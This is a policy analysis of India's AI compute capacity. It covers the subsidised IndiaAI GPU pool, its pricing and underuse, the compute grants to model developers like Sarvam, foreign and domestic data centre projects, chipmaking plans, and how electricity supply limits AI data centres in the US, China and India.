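An applicant registers on the IndiaAI Compute Portal, which is open to start-ups, small businesses, universities, students and government bodies, and then requests chips for a particular project. According to *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026), IndiaAI considers whether the applicant is eligible, how many hours it wants and how much subsidy it needs, and reviews large requests more closely. If IndiaAI approves the request, a private provider supplies the chips. IndiaAI's register of grants has columns for the provider, the type and number of GPUs, the subsidy, the length of the project and the date by which the applicant must start.

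Suppose a university wants 64 H100s for 30 days, or about 46,000 GPU-hours. The lowest bid for a one-month rental is ₹134 per GPU-hour, so the bill is about ₹6.2 million ($69,000). The government pays up to 40 percent of it, and the university pays the rest, at least $41,000.

In March 2026, government bodies had 78 of the 190 approved projects, start-ups and small businesses had 76, and academics and established researchers had 27, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem* (2026). Yet academics and their institutions made up 114 of the 305 users that Jain and Thakur counted in January. Several academics may share one project, but some have probably registered without getting any chips.

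### What ₹65 an hour buys

Officials usually advertise the pool at ₹65 ($0.72) per GPU-hour, an average price after the subsidy across chips of very different speeds. The average bid in the first tender was ₹115.85, or about ₹70 after a 40 percent discount, which is close to the advertised price. The table applies the same discount to the lowest on-demand bids for single chips in *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025), a release from the government's Press Information Bureau.

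| Chip | Lowest bid per hour | User's price after a 40% subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia L4 | ₹45 | ₹27 ($0.30) |
| Nvidia L40S | ₹68 | ₹41 ($0.45) |
| Nvidia H200 | ₹140 | ₹84 ($0.93) |
| Nvidia H100 | ₹153 | ₹92 ($1.02) |
| AMD MI300X | ₹168 | ₹101 ($1.12) |
| Nvidia B200 | ₹323 | ₹194 ($2.15) |

The L4 and L40S are small chips for inference and light work. Nobody would train a large language model on them, so a model developer pays well above ₹65. A minister gave Parliament the same H100 price, ₹92, in July 2025, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025). The H200 has faster memory than the H100 and is cheaper only because a different company bid for it. The B200 costs about twice as much as an H100 but is more than twice as fast, so it gives slightly more computing power for the money.

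Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates* reported that in January 2025 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, compared the average bid of ₹115.85 an hour with a global price of $2.50 to $3. The comparison was misleading if the global price was for a high-end chip, because the Indian average included much weaker ones. But market prices have since risen, and the pool is now much cheaper than renting at market rates. Users pay $1.02 an hour for an H100, which is less than half the $2.35 that SemiAnalysis reported for one-year contracts in March 2026, and 30 percent of the $3.39 median for on-demand rental later that year.

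The government and the user each pay part of the provider's bid, so the provider receives the full amount. The bid for an H100 is $1.70 an hour. By late 2026, a provider could have earned twice that by renting the chip on demand at the market price.

### Offered, installed, granted and used

The figure of 38,231 GPUs counts those that companies have offered, whether or not they have installed them. In June 2025, companies had installed about 17,300 of the roughly 34,000 GPUs they had offered by then, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*. E2E Networks said it had installed all its GPUs, while Jio Platforms and CtrlS had not deployed any, according to Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission*.

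The best figures on how many of the GPUs are in use come from a letter IndiaAI sent to its providers. *The Economic Times* reported the letter, and an independent analysis on veda.ng repeats its figures. Providers had committed 33,099 GPUs, IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of them to users, and users were running 7,418, or 22 percent of those committed. The government has not given these figures to Parliament, although journalists sometimes present them beside parliamentary answers. In March 2026, telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) also put use at a fifth.

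In August 2026 a minister told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, that IndiaAI had granted 9.3 million GPU-hours (93.18 lakh) to 237 projects, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). If all 38,231 GPUs ran for a year, they would supply about 335 million hours, so the grants come to less than 3 percent of one year's capacity. The average project received about 39,000 hours, enough to run 54 chips for a month.

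However, the 9.3 million hours cannot include all the grants to model developers. Sarvam AI, a start-up building large language models, received 4,096 H100s for six months, according to Indian Startup News. That is 17.9 million GPU-hours, almost twice the total for all 237 projects.

IndiaAI's register of users confirms that the parliamentary total of 9.3 million hours is incomplete. An undated version of the register, *Number of Our Users*, puts allocated subsidies at ₹1,326 crore. Divided by 9.3 million hours, that is more than ₹1,400 an hour, over three times the highest price for any single chip in the 2025 tender list. At the H100 price, ₹1,326 crore would cover about 217 million hours if the government paid 40 percent of the price, or 87 million if it paid all of it.

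IndiaAI has therefore probably promised between a quarter and two-thirds of a year's capacity, although some grants may last longer than a year. The 3 percent figure is a fair measure of what ordinary applicants have received, but not of the whole pool. The letter is a better guide to actual use. If the 7,418 GPUs ran all year, they would supply 65 million GPU-hours, a little less than the 70 million needed for one 10^26 FLOP training run.

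### How much money has arrived

By 9 February 2026, almost two years after the cabinet approved the Mission, IndiaAI had received ₹401 crore ($45 million), or 3.9 percent of the five-year budget. According to veda.ng, this figure comes from an annex to the government's 13 February answer to Question 1668 in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament.

The annual budgets have also been far below a fifth of the total. The Mission spent ₹19 crore in the financial year to March 2025, according to *India AI Mission* (2026), an analysis by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute. The government planned ₹2,000 crore for the following year, cut this to ₹800 crore, and then budgeted ₹1,000 crore for the year to March 2027. Even if the Mission spends the full ₹800 crore and ₹1,000 crore, it will have used only about 18 percent of its total budget in its first three financial years.

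Low use explains part of the low spending, because the government owes a provider little until somebody rents its chips. A larger annual budget would not have helped much unless IndiaAI had also approved more projects or paid more of each user's bill.

### Compute for model developers

IndiaAI chooses the developers of large models through a separate competition. It called for proposals in January 2025 and had received 506 by the end of April. Experts evaluated them in several stages. Sarvam was the first winner, chosen from an initial group of 67 applicants. It planned to build a model with 120 billion parameters. In May IndiaAI added Soket AI, which planned a model of the same size, and two companies working mainly on speech, Gnani AI and Gan AI.

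Eight more followed in September 2025, according to Jain and Thakur. They included BharatGen, a group led by the engineering university IIT Bombay, and the technology companies Fractal Analytics and Tech Mahindra. By July 2026 the government had selected 20 proposals, 12 for large models and eight for small ones. The developers keep the intellectual property.

Yotta supplied all 4,096 of Sarvam's H100s. At 40 percent utilisation they could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in six months, a quarter of what the run in the worked example needs. The bill was ₹246.71 crore ($27 million), of which the government's subsidy covered ₹98.68 crore, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. The full bill works out at about ₹138 per GPU-hour, in line with the tender prices.

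According to IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products*, BharatGen received much more than Sarvam, between ₹900 crore and ₹989 crore ($100–110 million), mostly as a compute subsidy. At the full H100 price, all of this money would buy about 60 million GPU-hours, nearly enough for a 10^26 FLOP run. But such a run would need about 7,000 linked chips for a year, and the grant does not guarantee access to a cluster of that size. If IndiaAI's register includes both grants, BharatGen and Sarvam account for at least three-quarters of the subsidies listed.

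Published accounts differ on how much of a model developer's bill the state pays. Sarvam's subsidy is 40 percent, the same as for other users. Outlook Business reported in 2025 that the government would cover 100 percent for foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks). A government backgrounder from February 2026 described grants and equity covering up to 25 percent of compute costs, according to PIB.

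IndiaAI's call for proposals also allowed the government to take equity in the developers it supported, according to Outlook Business' *Govt May Take Equity Stake In AI model Makers*. It offered them money or compute credits in stages, as they met agreed milestones. When critics asked why a model built with public money would not be open, Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar described his company's support as compute for equity. Sarvam then agreed to release its models openly, as Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs* reported.

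The government was expected to get 1 to 2 percent of Sarvam through convertible debentures, which are loans that later turn into shares. The plan was linked to a funding round that valued Sarvam at $1.5 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. At that valuation the stake would be worth $15–30 million, while the 40 percent subsidy covered only about $11 million of the $27 million bill. The government may therefore be financing part of Sarvam's own share of the bill in return for stock, which would explain the reports of 100 percent support. The arithmetic doesn't prove this, because the debentures might convert at a discount.

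### Why so many chips are unused

telecomlive blames the low use on slow installation, slow allocation and users' lack of money. IndiaAI's letter to providers helps to separate these causes. More than 20,000 committed GPUs had no user at all, because IndiaAI had received too few suitable requests, had not yet approved them, or could not assign chips that providers had not installed. Another 5,200 had been assigned but were not running. Approval can't have been the obstacle for those, so either the provider wasn't ready or the user couldn't start, perhaps because it couldn't pay its share.

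Government officials mainly blame weak demand. One told Business Standard in October, "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now" (*Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026). But a year earlier, many start-up founders had called access to GPUs, particularly the newest, their biggest challenge, and more than 500 proposals for models were still waiting for approval, according to Inc42's *Inside India's High-Stakes Bet To Build Its Own GPT*. Both accounts can be true if ordinary users want few chips while a small number of model developers want thousands of linked ones.

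Even successful applicants have had to wait for clear terms. Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* quotes Soket's founder, Abhishek Upperwal, as saying that his company had requested ₹14.5 crore in cash to prepare training data but had no formal letter promising it. He expected to get the GPUs but was unsure about the money. Without that money, a developer can have chips reserved but no training data ready.

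Users also complain about short leases. Abhijeet Kate of the consultancy digiCloud Solutions told Singh that, with a seven-day cap, a fine-tuning job may not finish before the lease ends. The tender lists prices for rentals of up to a year and Sarvam received six months, so the cap can't apply to everyone. Kate also said that start-ups often promise customers fixed prices for long periods and can't absorb a sudden rise in the cost of compute.

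Omprakash Subbarao, who runs the research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, wants model developers to get commitments of several years. He also said that many of the pool's GPUs suit inference better than training, which the tender figures only partly support. The first round included 12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s, according to Business Standard, and Yotta won approval for 8,192 B200s in the second. Together, these chips make up almost 60 percent of the pool and have a combined peak speed equal to that of about 33,000 H100s. His description could still fit the chips available to users if providers have installed fewer of the expensive chips than of the cheap ones.

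The larger problem for training is that the chips are spread over 14 or 15 companies' data centres. If all 38,231 GPUs were H100s on one site, they could complete the 10^26 FLOP run in about eleven weeks. Yotta's 8,192 B200s, linked together and given to one developer, would take about five months, and Sarvam's 4,096 H100s would take nearly two years.

Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India told Singh that the government should concentrate its subsidised GPUs on a few developers because size matters so much in frontier models. Vaishnaw has defended a wider distribution, saying in May 2025 that technology "should not be left in the hands of a few." IndiaAI gives small grants to hundreds of users, but most of the subsidy in its register appears to go to two developers.

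The government has also ordered its own 1.1-exaflop (approximately) system for a public data centre in Delhi. If that figure refers to 16-bit calculations, the system will equal about 1,100 H100s, too few to change what Indian developers can train.

### What the next phase would change

In February 2026 Vaishnaw promised 20,000 more GPUs "in the coming weeks," according to PIB's *India's AI Moment* (2026). In October the government was still running a tender for 10,000 GPUs. It has also considered nearly doubling the Mission's budget to about ₹20,000 crore over five years so it can add GPUs and support more developers, according to Outlook Business' *Explained*.

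The new tender would shift the cost of idle chips from providers to the government. Until now, a provider has earned nothing from the Mission when no approved user rents its GPUs. In the new round, the government plans to buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders and give it out as people apply. Providers would then have a guaranteed customer, which should make it easier for them to raise money and install chips on time.

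Such a guarantee would cost about ₹5,000 crore for 10,000 GPUs over five years. That assumes 438 million GPU-hours at ₹115 each, the average Business Standard gives after three rounds. The total is more than the Mission's entire compute budget, and the annual cost of about ₹1,000 crore equals the Mission's full budget for 2026–27. Users' payments would return some of the money, but only if there was demand for the chips. The government will need a larger budget, cheaper chips or a smaller purchase than officials have described.

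Officials also plan to let providers rent their GPUs to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates. The providers asked for this so that they could stay profitable until Indian demand grows. The plan makes sense for chips that would otherwise be idle, and customers should be easy to find because compute is scarce elsewhere. But if a foreign customer rents the chips on a long contract, an Indian developer that needs several thousand of them a year later may find none available, even though official totals still include them.

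Providers will have good reason to prefer foreign customers, who may pay up to twice the tender price for an H100. The five years of prepaid time would keep the 10,000 new GPUs available to Indian users, but the 38,231 older ones would stay available to them only if the government reserved some or paid more. The US licensing rule for data centres with large Chinese customers would also apply to these providers.

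## Who is building India's large data centres, and for whom?

Private companies plan to build data centres in India with far more computing power than the subsidised pool. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have promised the most money and will use the sites for their own services and for cloud customers. Reliance Industries, an Indian conglomerate, is building one data centre for itself and another for Meta. Yotta, which supplied Sarvam's chips, plans to buy 95,000 more chips.

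| Project | Owner | Main user | Planned size | Money committed | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visakhapatnam | Google, with the Adani group as builder | Google and its cloud customers | about 1 gigawatt | $15 billion | under construction; first phase due in 2028 |
| Hyderabad | Microsoft | cloud customers | not published | part of $20.5 billion for India | operating since August |
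| Hyderabad and Mumbai | Amazon | cloud customers | not published | over $21 billion, 2026–2030 | older sites operating; a new one begun |
| Jamnagar | Reliance | Reliance and its customers | 120 megawatts at first | not published | first phase due by the end of 2026 |
| Jamnagar | Reliance | Meta | 168 megawatts | not published | due by mid-2028 |
| Delhi | Yotta | not published | 120 megawatts | about $8.25 billion (planned) | chip order still being arranged in September; due in 2027 |

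### What is running so far

Only Microsoft and Amazon were clearly serving customers from these sites by late 2026. Microsoft's Hyderabad centre is the first result of a $17.5 billion pledge from December 2025, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft brings its fourth Indian cloud region online in Hyderabad* (2026). Microsoft (2026) gives no power capacity or chip count for the centre. Early customers include HDFC Bank, which wants it partly as a backup for its existing systems, an ordinary cloud use that doesn't require a large training cluster. Amazon had invested $1.3 billion in its Hyderabad sites by the end of 2025, so most of its $21 billion is still only planned.

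Google's $15 billion hub in Vizag is the largest project. It will have three campuses (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *Google’s $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services*). The state's chief minister has set the opening for 15 August 2028, India's Independence Day (Aruna, 2026, *Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028*). Google calls the hub "gigawatt-scale", but $15 billion would pay for less than half a gigawatt at the cost per gigawatt of Amazon's New Carlisle campus, including chips, so Google will have to spend more or fill the site slowly.

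Lawsuits could also delay Google's project in Visakhapatnam. AsiaOne's *Google's $19b India data centre project battles water, wildlife concerns* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a case in the state's high court and three more in India's environmental court. Visakhapatnam receives 410 million litres of water a day but needs 480 million, and campaigners object to a reported promise to guarantee the project water for 20 years. The state denies that the data centres will use water meant for homes or villages, and Google says it will cool them with air.

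Reliance's own site could be the first in India with enough linked chips for a frontier training run. In June the company was preparing a first batch of Nvidia GB300s. Reliance Industries' *Transcript- RIL AGM* (2026) equates this batch to more than 75,000 H100s, rising to over 200,000 when the first 120 megawatts are fully in use. These figures are based on the chips' inference speed. By peak speed, 120 megawatts would support only about 107,000 H100-equivalents, if each GB300 draws 1,400 watts and the rest of the site uses as much again. A cluster of that size could finish the 10^26 FLOP run in about four weeks. The first batch would need about ten weeks if its H100-equivalent figure is scaled down in the same way.

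Yotta's building doesn't have enough power for the 95,000 chips it plans to install. Its 120 megawatts would give each chip about 1,260 watts, less than a GB300 uses before any cooling or networking. The cost is also unclear. Yotta's chief executive, Sunil Gupta, told an interviewer that the 50,000 chips that are Nvidia's new Vera Rubins would cost about $7.5 billion with networking, and construction another $750 million. Compute Forecast's *Yotta’s $7.5B GPU Bet Reshapes India’s AI Race* (2026) quotes him but also applies the $7.5 billion to the whole order. Gupta's version works out to $150,000 per Vera Rubin, while spreading the sum over the whole order gives $79,000 per chip, close to what Abilene cost. Either way, Yotta needs more than six times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget, and lenders will probably want to see long contracts with customers before lending.

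These sums are large for India but a small part of the American companies' spending. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have promised about $57 billion, mostly by 2030, or roughly $11 billion a year. They expect to spend about $590 billion worldwide in 2026.

### Taxes, land and approvals

Foreign cloud companies that used servers in India once risked being taxed there on part of their worldwide profit. India taxes foreign companies at 35 percent, and a company could spend years arguing with tax officials over how much of its profit came from those servers. The February 2026 budget removed that risk for foreign companies that serve customers abroad from Indian data centres by giving them a tax holiday until 2047.

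To qualify for the tax holiday, a foreign cloud company must use a data centre owned by an Indian company, which can be its own subsidiary, and sell to Indian customers through an Indian reseller that pays tax as usual. If the data centre company and the cloud company are related, tax officials will accept a profit of 15 percent on the data centre's costs. A subsidiary that spends $1 billion a year would report $150 million of profit and pay about $38 million in tax at India's usual rate of roughly 25 percent. Its parent would pay no Indian tax on profits from cloud sales to customers outside India.

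State governments compete for data centres by offering favourable terms on land, power and water. In October 2025 Priyank Kharge, technology minister of the rival state of Karnataka, said that Andhra Pradesh had offered Google incentives worth ₹22,000 crore ($2.4 billion), including cheaper land and water and refunds of state tax. That would be about a sixth of Google's planned investment and more than twice the total budget of the IndiaAI Mission.

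The central government wants quicker approvals as well. In September 2026 the commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, met data centre executives to discuss permits, land and power, according to Compute Forecast's *India’s $200 Billion Data Centre Ambition Puts Infrastructure at the Centre* (2026). He spoke of $200 billion of investment and at least 10 gigawatts of capacity by 2030. At New Carlisle's cost, $200 billion would buy about 6 gigawatts of AI data centres, so either the 10 gigawatts must include ordinary data centres or the $200 billion must exclude the cost of some of the chips.

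Constantin (2026), in *Meta strikes its first India data-centre deal with Reliance*, says that cheap power and land attract American companies to India. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that these matter much less than building quickly, which suggests that faster permits would help India more than discounts on land.

India gets investment, some tax revenue and some local industry in return for hosting the data centres. In December 2026, Google and Andhra Pradesh announced a plant in Visakhapatnam to assemble racks of AI hardware, along with a logistics centre and batteries for the local grid (The New Indian Express, *Google takes Vizag AI hub beyond digital infrastructure*, 2026). Google had already agreed to pay for the transmission lines for its AI hub there. The announcement doesn't present any of this as a condition of the state's support.

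India could instead ask for a share of a data centre's computing time. If Meta's 168-megawatt site has as much computing power per megawatt as New Carlisle, a tenth of its capacity would supply about 94 million GPU-hours a year, more than a 10^26 FLOP training run needs. Reliance Industries' announcement of the deal, *Reliance and Meta to Develop AI-Enabled Data Centre in Jamnagar, Gujarat* (2026), mentions no such share for Indian developers. If India insisted on one, it might lose the project to another country.

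### Who controls a data centre on Indian soil?

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), a University of Cambridge study, distinguishes two ways a country can take part in the AI supply chain. A country has a "territorial position" if the activity takes place within its borders, whoever owns it, and a "headquarters-linked position" if a company based there supplies the product, wherever it is made. Neither kind of position by itself gives a government control. Switzerland has nine positions through its companies but only one on its territory, while Vietnam has one through its companies and four on its territory.

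Microsoft's Hyderabad data centre is in India, but the company is headquartered in the United States. Reliance and Yotta are Indian companies with data centres in India, although an American company designs the chips they use and a Taiwanese factory makes them.

American companies hold most of the large contracts. Hyperscalers took more than 80 percent of the data centre capacity that customers leased or occupied in India in the first half of 2026, according to Compute Forecast. Hyperscalers also serve Indian customers, so this figure does not show how much of the work is for users abroad, and no reliable figure for that exists. The tax holiday rewards exports, and Meta's site will serve the company's "global infrastructure".

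The owner of a data centre can cut off a customer, and may have to if its home government or the government of another large market imposes sanctions on that customer. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara. The refiner lost access to its email and documents. It sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

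The case involved office software, not AI chips, but the same thing could happen to a developer during a training run. Indian courts can act against a company with staff and buildings in the country. Officials could seize a data centre, but they would struggle to run it without the owner's software, engineers and spare parts. Indian ownership gives more protection, because the US government can stop future chip sales to Reliance but can't easily disable the chips Reliance already has.

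Distance hardly matters for training, so a developer in Bengaluru can rent chips in Texas as easily as in Hyderabad. A nearby data centre helps if the developer's data can't leave India, if the owner offers a lower price, or if the chips would otherwise be unavailable. Meta's site doesn't help Indian developers in any of these ways because Meta is not renting it out. Google, Microsoft and Amazon will rent to anyone, but at commercial prices, and an Indian start-up has to compete with their customers worldwide. So far the clearest help has come from Yotta, an Indian owner that supplied Sarvam's 4,096 H100s with a government subsidy.

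### Why Indian companies buy little training compute

Much of the subsidised pool of compute is idle, and few Indian companies are both able and willing to pay for the large cluster that a frontier model needs. While promoting a new data centre in June, Akash Ambani, who runs Reliance's telecoms and digital business, nevertheless told shareholders that scarce and expensive compute was the biggest obstacle to AI in India.

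India has little money for such risky projects. Stanford's AI Index put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $1.2 billion in India. India has probably not closed the gap, since four Chinese developers raised $27 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

Large Indian companies have the cash for frontier training runs. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the country's largest IT company, paid its shareholders about ₹45,600 crore ($5.1 billion) for the year to March 2025, or 94 percent of its profit. That would have paid for about thirty training runs of 10^26 FLOP. But its shareholders expect steady dividends, and a frontier model might earn nothing.

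A developer would also find it hard to earn the money back in India. Reliance gives its more than 500 million mobile customers free access to Google's paid AI service, and in November 2025 OpenAI began offering Indian users a free year of its cheapest ChatGPT plan. An Indian chatbot therefore competes with better-known products that cost nothing. The business market is small too. The research firm IDC, quoted by Microsoft, expects Indian spending on all public cloud services to grow 22 percent a year and reach $45.7 billion in 2030. That implies about $20 billion in 2026, less than a third of Anthropic's annualised revenue.

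The structure of India's IT industry also matters, because much of its work consists of installing, adapting and maintaining other companies' software. Indian technology companies had revenue of about $283 billion in the year to March 2025, mostly from exports. They are buying AI from other companies too. TCS, Infosys, Wipro and LTM have signed up for more than 400,000 seats of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. At the list price of $30 a month, these would cost $144 million a year, nearly as much as the 10^26 FLOP run, though such large customers probably get a discount. The purchase makes sense for a services company because it can charge clients for using the tool straight away.

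### Chips made in India

The government also wants India to make more of the hardware. The India Semiconductor Mission, which it launched in December 2021 with ₹76,000 crore ($8.4 billion), pays up to half the cost of approved factories. By November 2026 the mission had approved 12 projects, five of which had begun commercial production, according to IANS's *India targets indigenous GPU development in 2 years to boost semiconductor ambitions* (2026). Most of these projects package and test chips, which takes less capital and expertise than making them.

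The main exception is a ₹91,000 crore ($10 billion) factory that Tata Electronics is building at Dholera, in Gujarat, with technology from Taiwan's Powerchip. It is meant to produce up to 50,000 wafers a month, on processes from 110 down to 28 nanometres. Such chips are useful in cars, power supplies and displays, but even the 28-nanometre process, which TSMC began using for mass production in 2011, is several generations behind SMIC's 7-nanometre one.

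In November 2026 S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, said India should have its own GPU in about 24 months, in an interview quoted in Tom's Hardware's *India targets creating homegrown GPUs within 2 years*. India has many experienced chip engineers, many of whom work in the local offices of American companies, so it could plausibly design a modest GPU by late 2028.

Making the chip is harder. Google's first TPU, which it began using in 2015, shows roughly what a 28-nanometre factory can produce. It performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about 5 percent of an H100's peak, and Google used it to run models, not train them. For a faster chip, India would have to go to TSMC or another foreign manufacturer and probably buy high-bandwidth memory from South Korea. American export law would still apply to that chip.

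An Indian GPU could replace imported chips for light inference, such as speech recognition in government services, where the state can guarantee orders. C-DAC, the government's computing centre, already designs servers that could hold it. The GPU would not replace the H100s and B200s that developers use for training. It would also need software that people want to use, which Huawei still struggles to produce after years of work with much larger customers.

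### Build or adapt?

Indian business leaders disagree about how much of this construction is worthwhile. Mukesh Ambani, Reliance's chairman, told shareholders that India "should not be a mere consumer of AI created elsewhere" and called for self-sufficiency in AI. Supporters of this view argue that banks, hospitals and government offices will come to depend on AI as they do on electricity, and that a foreign government could then threaten to cut off access. They also expect models built in India to handle its languages better, and worry that engineers will not learn to train large models without doing it themselves.

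Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, took the opposite view in 2024, saying "Our goal should not be to build one more LLM" (large language model). He wanted Indian companies to leave that expense to Silicon Valley and use its models to build smaller ones for Indian needs. The government sees a similar opportunity for the IT industry, according to Tom's Hardware, which reports a comparison with the year-2000 bug. Indian companies won many of their first big foreign clients by fixing old software before 2000, most of it written by others.

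Cost supports Nilekani's position. Reliance says it invested $68 billion in the past five years, almost a third of the total for India's top 50 companies. Those 50 companies therefore invested a little over $40 billion a year in everything from refineries to telephone masts, about as much as Anthropic now spends annually on compute and related infrastructure. India could afford one 10^26 FLOP training run, but it could not afford to keep pace with the frontier for long.

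The fear of being cut off is a better reason to own chips than to train frontier models. A company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it on its own hardware whatever the developer or its government later decides, though it may not get the next version. Reliance is already doing something similar by buying its own chips and working with Meta to offer Indian businesses the open-weight Llama models, hosted in India. Such a system still depends on foreign companies for new chips and better models, but a dispute with one of them would not immediately shut it down.

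## Where does electricity limit AI data centres?

A developer that has bought AI chips still needs a site with enough electricity to run them. At the end of 2025, the Abilene campus had about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and just over 200 megawatts of computing load, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. That is about 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of surrounding equipment. If the chips ran all year, they would use about 1.75 terawatt-hours (TWh; one TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours). At 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, this electricity would cost about $158 million, or 2 percent of the cost of building and equipping that part of the campus. This helps explain why a delay costs developers more than expensive power does.

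### What a large site needs

A site of this size takes power from high-voltage lines through its own substation, where transformers lower the voltage. Before connecting the site, the grid operator studies whether the lines and power plants can carry the extra load at the busiest hour of the year. If they can't, more lines or power plants are needed.

During training, an AI data centre's chips pause together to exchange results, so the site's electricity demand can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a report by the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body. Batteries smooth out these swings and keep the site running during a power cut until diesel generators start. A training run can manage with less backup power because the developer regularly saves a copy of the model and can restart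 from the last one.

Cooling needs electricity, water or both. Evaporating water removes heat with less electricity than blowing air does, but the water is lost.

| | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating capacity added in 2025 | about 53 gigawatts | 543 gigawatts | about 50 gigawatts |
| Industrial power price per kilowatt-hour | about 9 cents | about 9 cents; 6 cents with western discounts | 8–10 cents |
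| Time from approval to first running chips | about 24 months | – | probably two to three years |
| Data centre electricity use | about 185 TWh (2024) | about 170 TWh (2025) | at most 13 TWh (2025) |
| Forecast for 2030 | 425 TWh | 290–774 TWh | at most 88 TWh, if capacity reaches 10 gigawatts |

The prices are rough averages and vary a lot within each country. The times are based on estimates by Phillips-Robins and colleagues and include sites that generate their own power, so a grid connection alone often takes longer. The Indian figures unrealistically assume that the country's data centres, which had about 1.5 gigawatts of capacity in total in 2025, run at full power all year.

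### The United States: waiting for a connection

Electricity demand in the United States grew little for about fifteen years. Data centres now account for about half of its growth, and IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projects that their consumption will rise by 130 percent between 2024 and 2030. In Texas, requests to connect large loads, most of them data centres, grew from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to more than 230 gigawatts in January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 gigawatts. Many of these projects will never be built, but the grid operator has to work out which ones are speculative.

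The United States added more than four times as much power capacity in 2025 as Nvidia's chips for 2026 would need worldwide. At 2 kilowatts each, the 5.9 million chips would need about 12 gigawatts. But most of the added capacity was solar panels and batteries, often far from the data centres. New generating projects in 2024 waited a median of 30 months for approval and took another 35 months to start operating. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive.

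Many developers have therefore decided to burn gas on site. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, counts 47 gigawatts of such projects for American data centres, and satellite images show that about a fifth have started clearing land or building. A site without a grid connection needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than its demand, because it must have spare turbines for breakdowns and sudden swings. Turbines are also scarce, and GE Vernova has sold out through 2028. The IEA expects only 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to be powering data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Most operators plan to switch to the grid when they can, because it is cheaper.

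The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, is trying to shorten the wait for grid connections. In June 2026 it ordered six regional grid operators to justify or rewrite their rules for new customers of 50 megawatts or more. *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (Wilson and Li, 2026) explains that FERC wants studies finished within 60 to 90 days, financial commitments that discourage speculative requests, and quicker treatment for data centres that bring their own generation. Wilson and Li expect the order to have little immediate effect.

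PJM runs the grid in all or part of thirteen states, including Virginia, which has a huge cluster of data centres. It had planned to cut supply to large customers that didn't bring matching generation. FERC rejected most of this plan in October because it intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In November PJM proposed a single one-year study of new loads and new power plants together (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That is much longer than 90 days, although it would also cover the plants. PJM also has a temporary fast track for power plants of at least 250 megawatts. It accepts up to ten requests a year and takes about ten months to produce a connection agreement (Orrick, 2026, *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large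 Load Interconnection Policies*).

In July 2025, President Trump ordered faster federal environmental reviews for large data centres, but states and counties decide where most of them may be built. Residents object to noise, water use, pollution from turbines and the risk of higher bills. The monitoring group Data Center Watch counted 20 projects, worth $98 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between April and June 2025.

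A cheaper remedy is for data centres to use less power when the grid is most strained. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the existing grid could serve about 76 gigawatts of new load if those customers cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25%. FERC's orders encourage contracts for such cuts. A developer can pause a training run for a few hours, though it earns nothing from its chips during the pause.

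Power probably limits American developers slightly more than chips do in 2026. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company had chips in stock that it couldn't plug in, and the search for 20-megawatt sites described earlier suggests that the problem has persisted. Chips are also scarce, and the IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027. If grid connections speed up and turbine makers expand before memory makers do, chips will be the tighter limit by 2030.

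### China: plenty of power, in the wrong place

China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States (Yew and Wen, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, 2026). It added 543 gigawatts of capacity that year, more than ten times the American figure (Energy Connects, *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk*, 2026). State-owned companies build most of the large plants and nearly all the long-distance transmission lines. They can borrow cheaply and start building before customers have signed up, and local objections seldom stop them.

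Power lines matter because China's best wind and solar sites are in the north and west, while most demand is near the south-eastern coast. The energy researcher Anders Hove says in Al Jazeera's *China’s secret weapon in AI race with US* that cities such as Beijing and Shanghai have their own supply problems and restrict new data centres. The programme to move computing west is partly a response to these problems. A State Grid engineer quoted in Global Neighbours' *China's AI boom is rewiring its power grid* worries less about the total amount of energy than about meeting demand at each moment.

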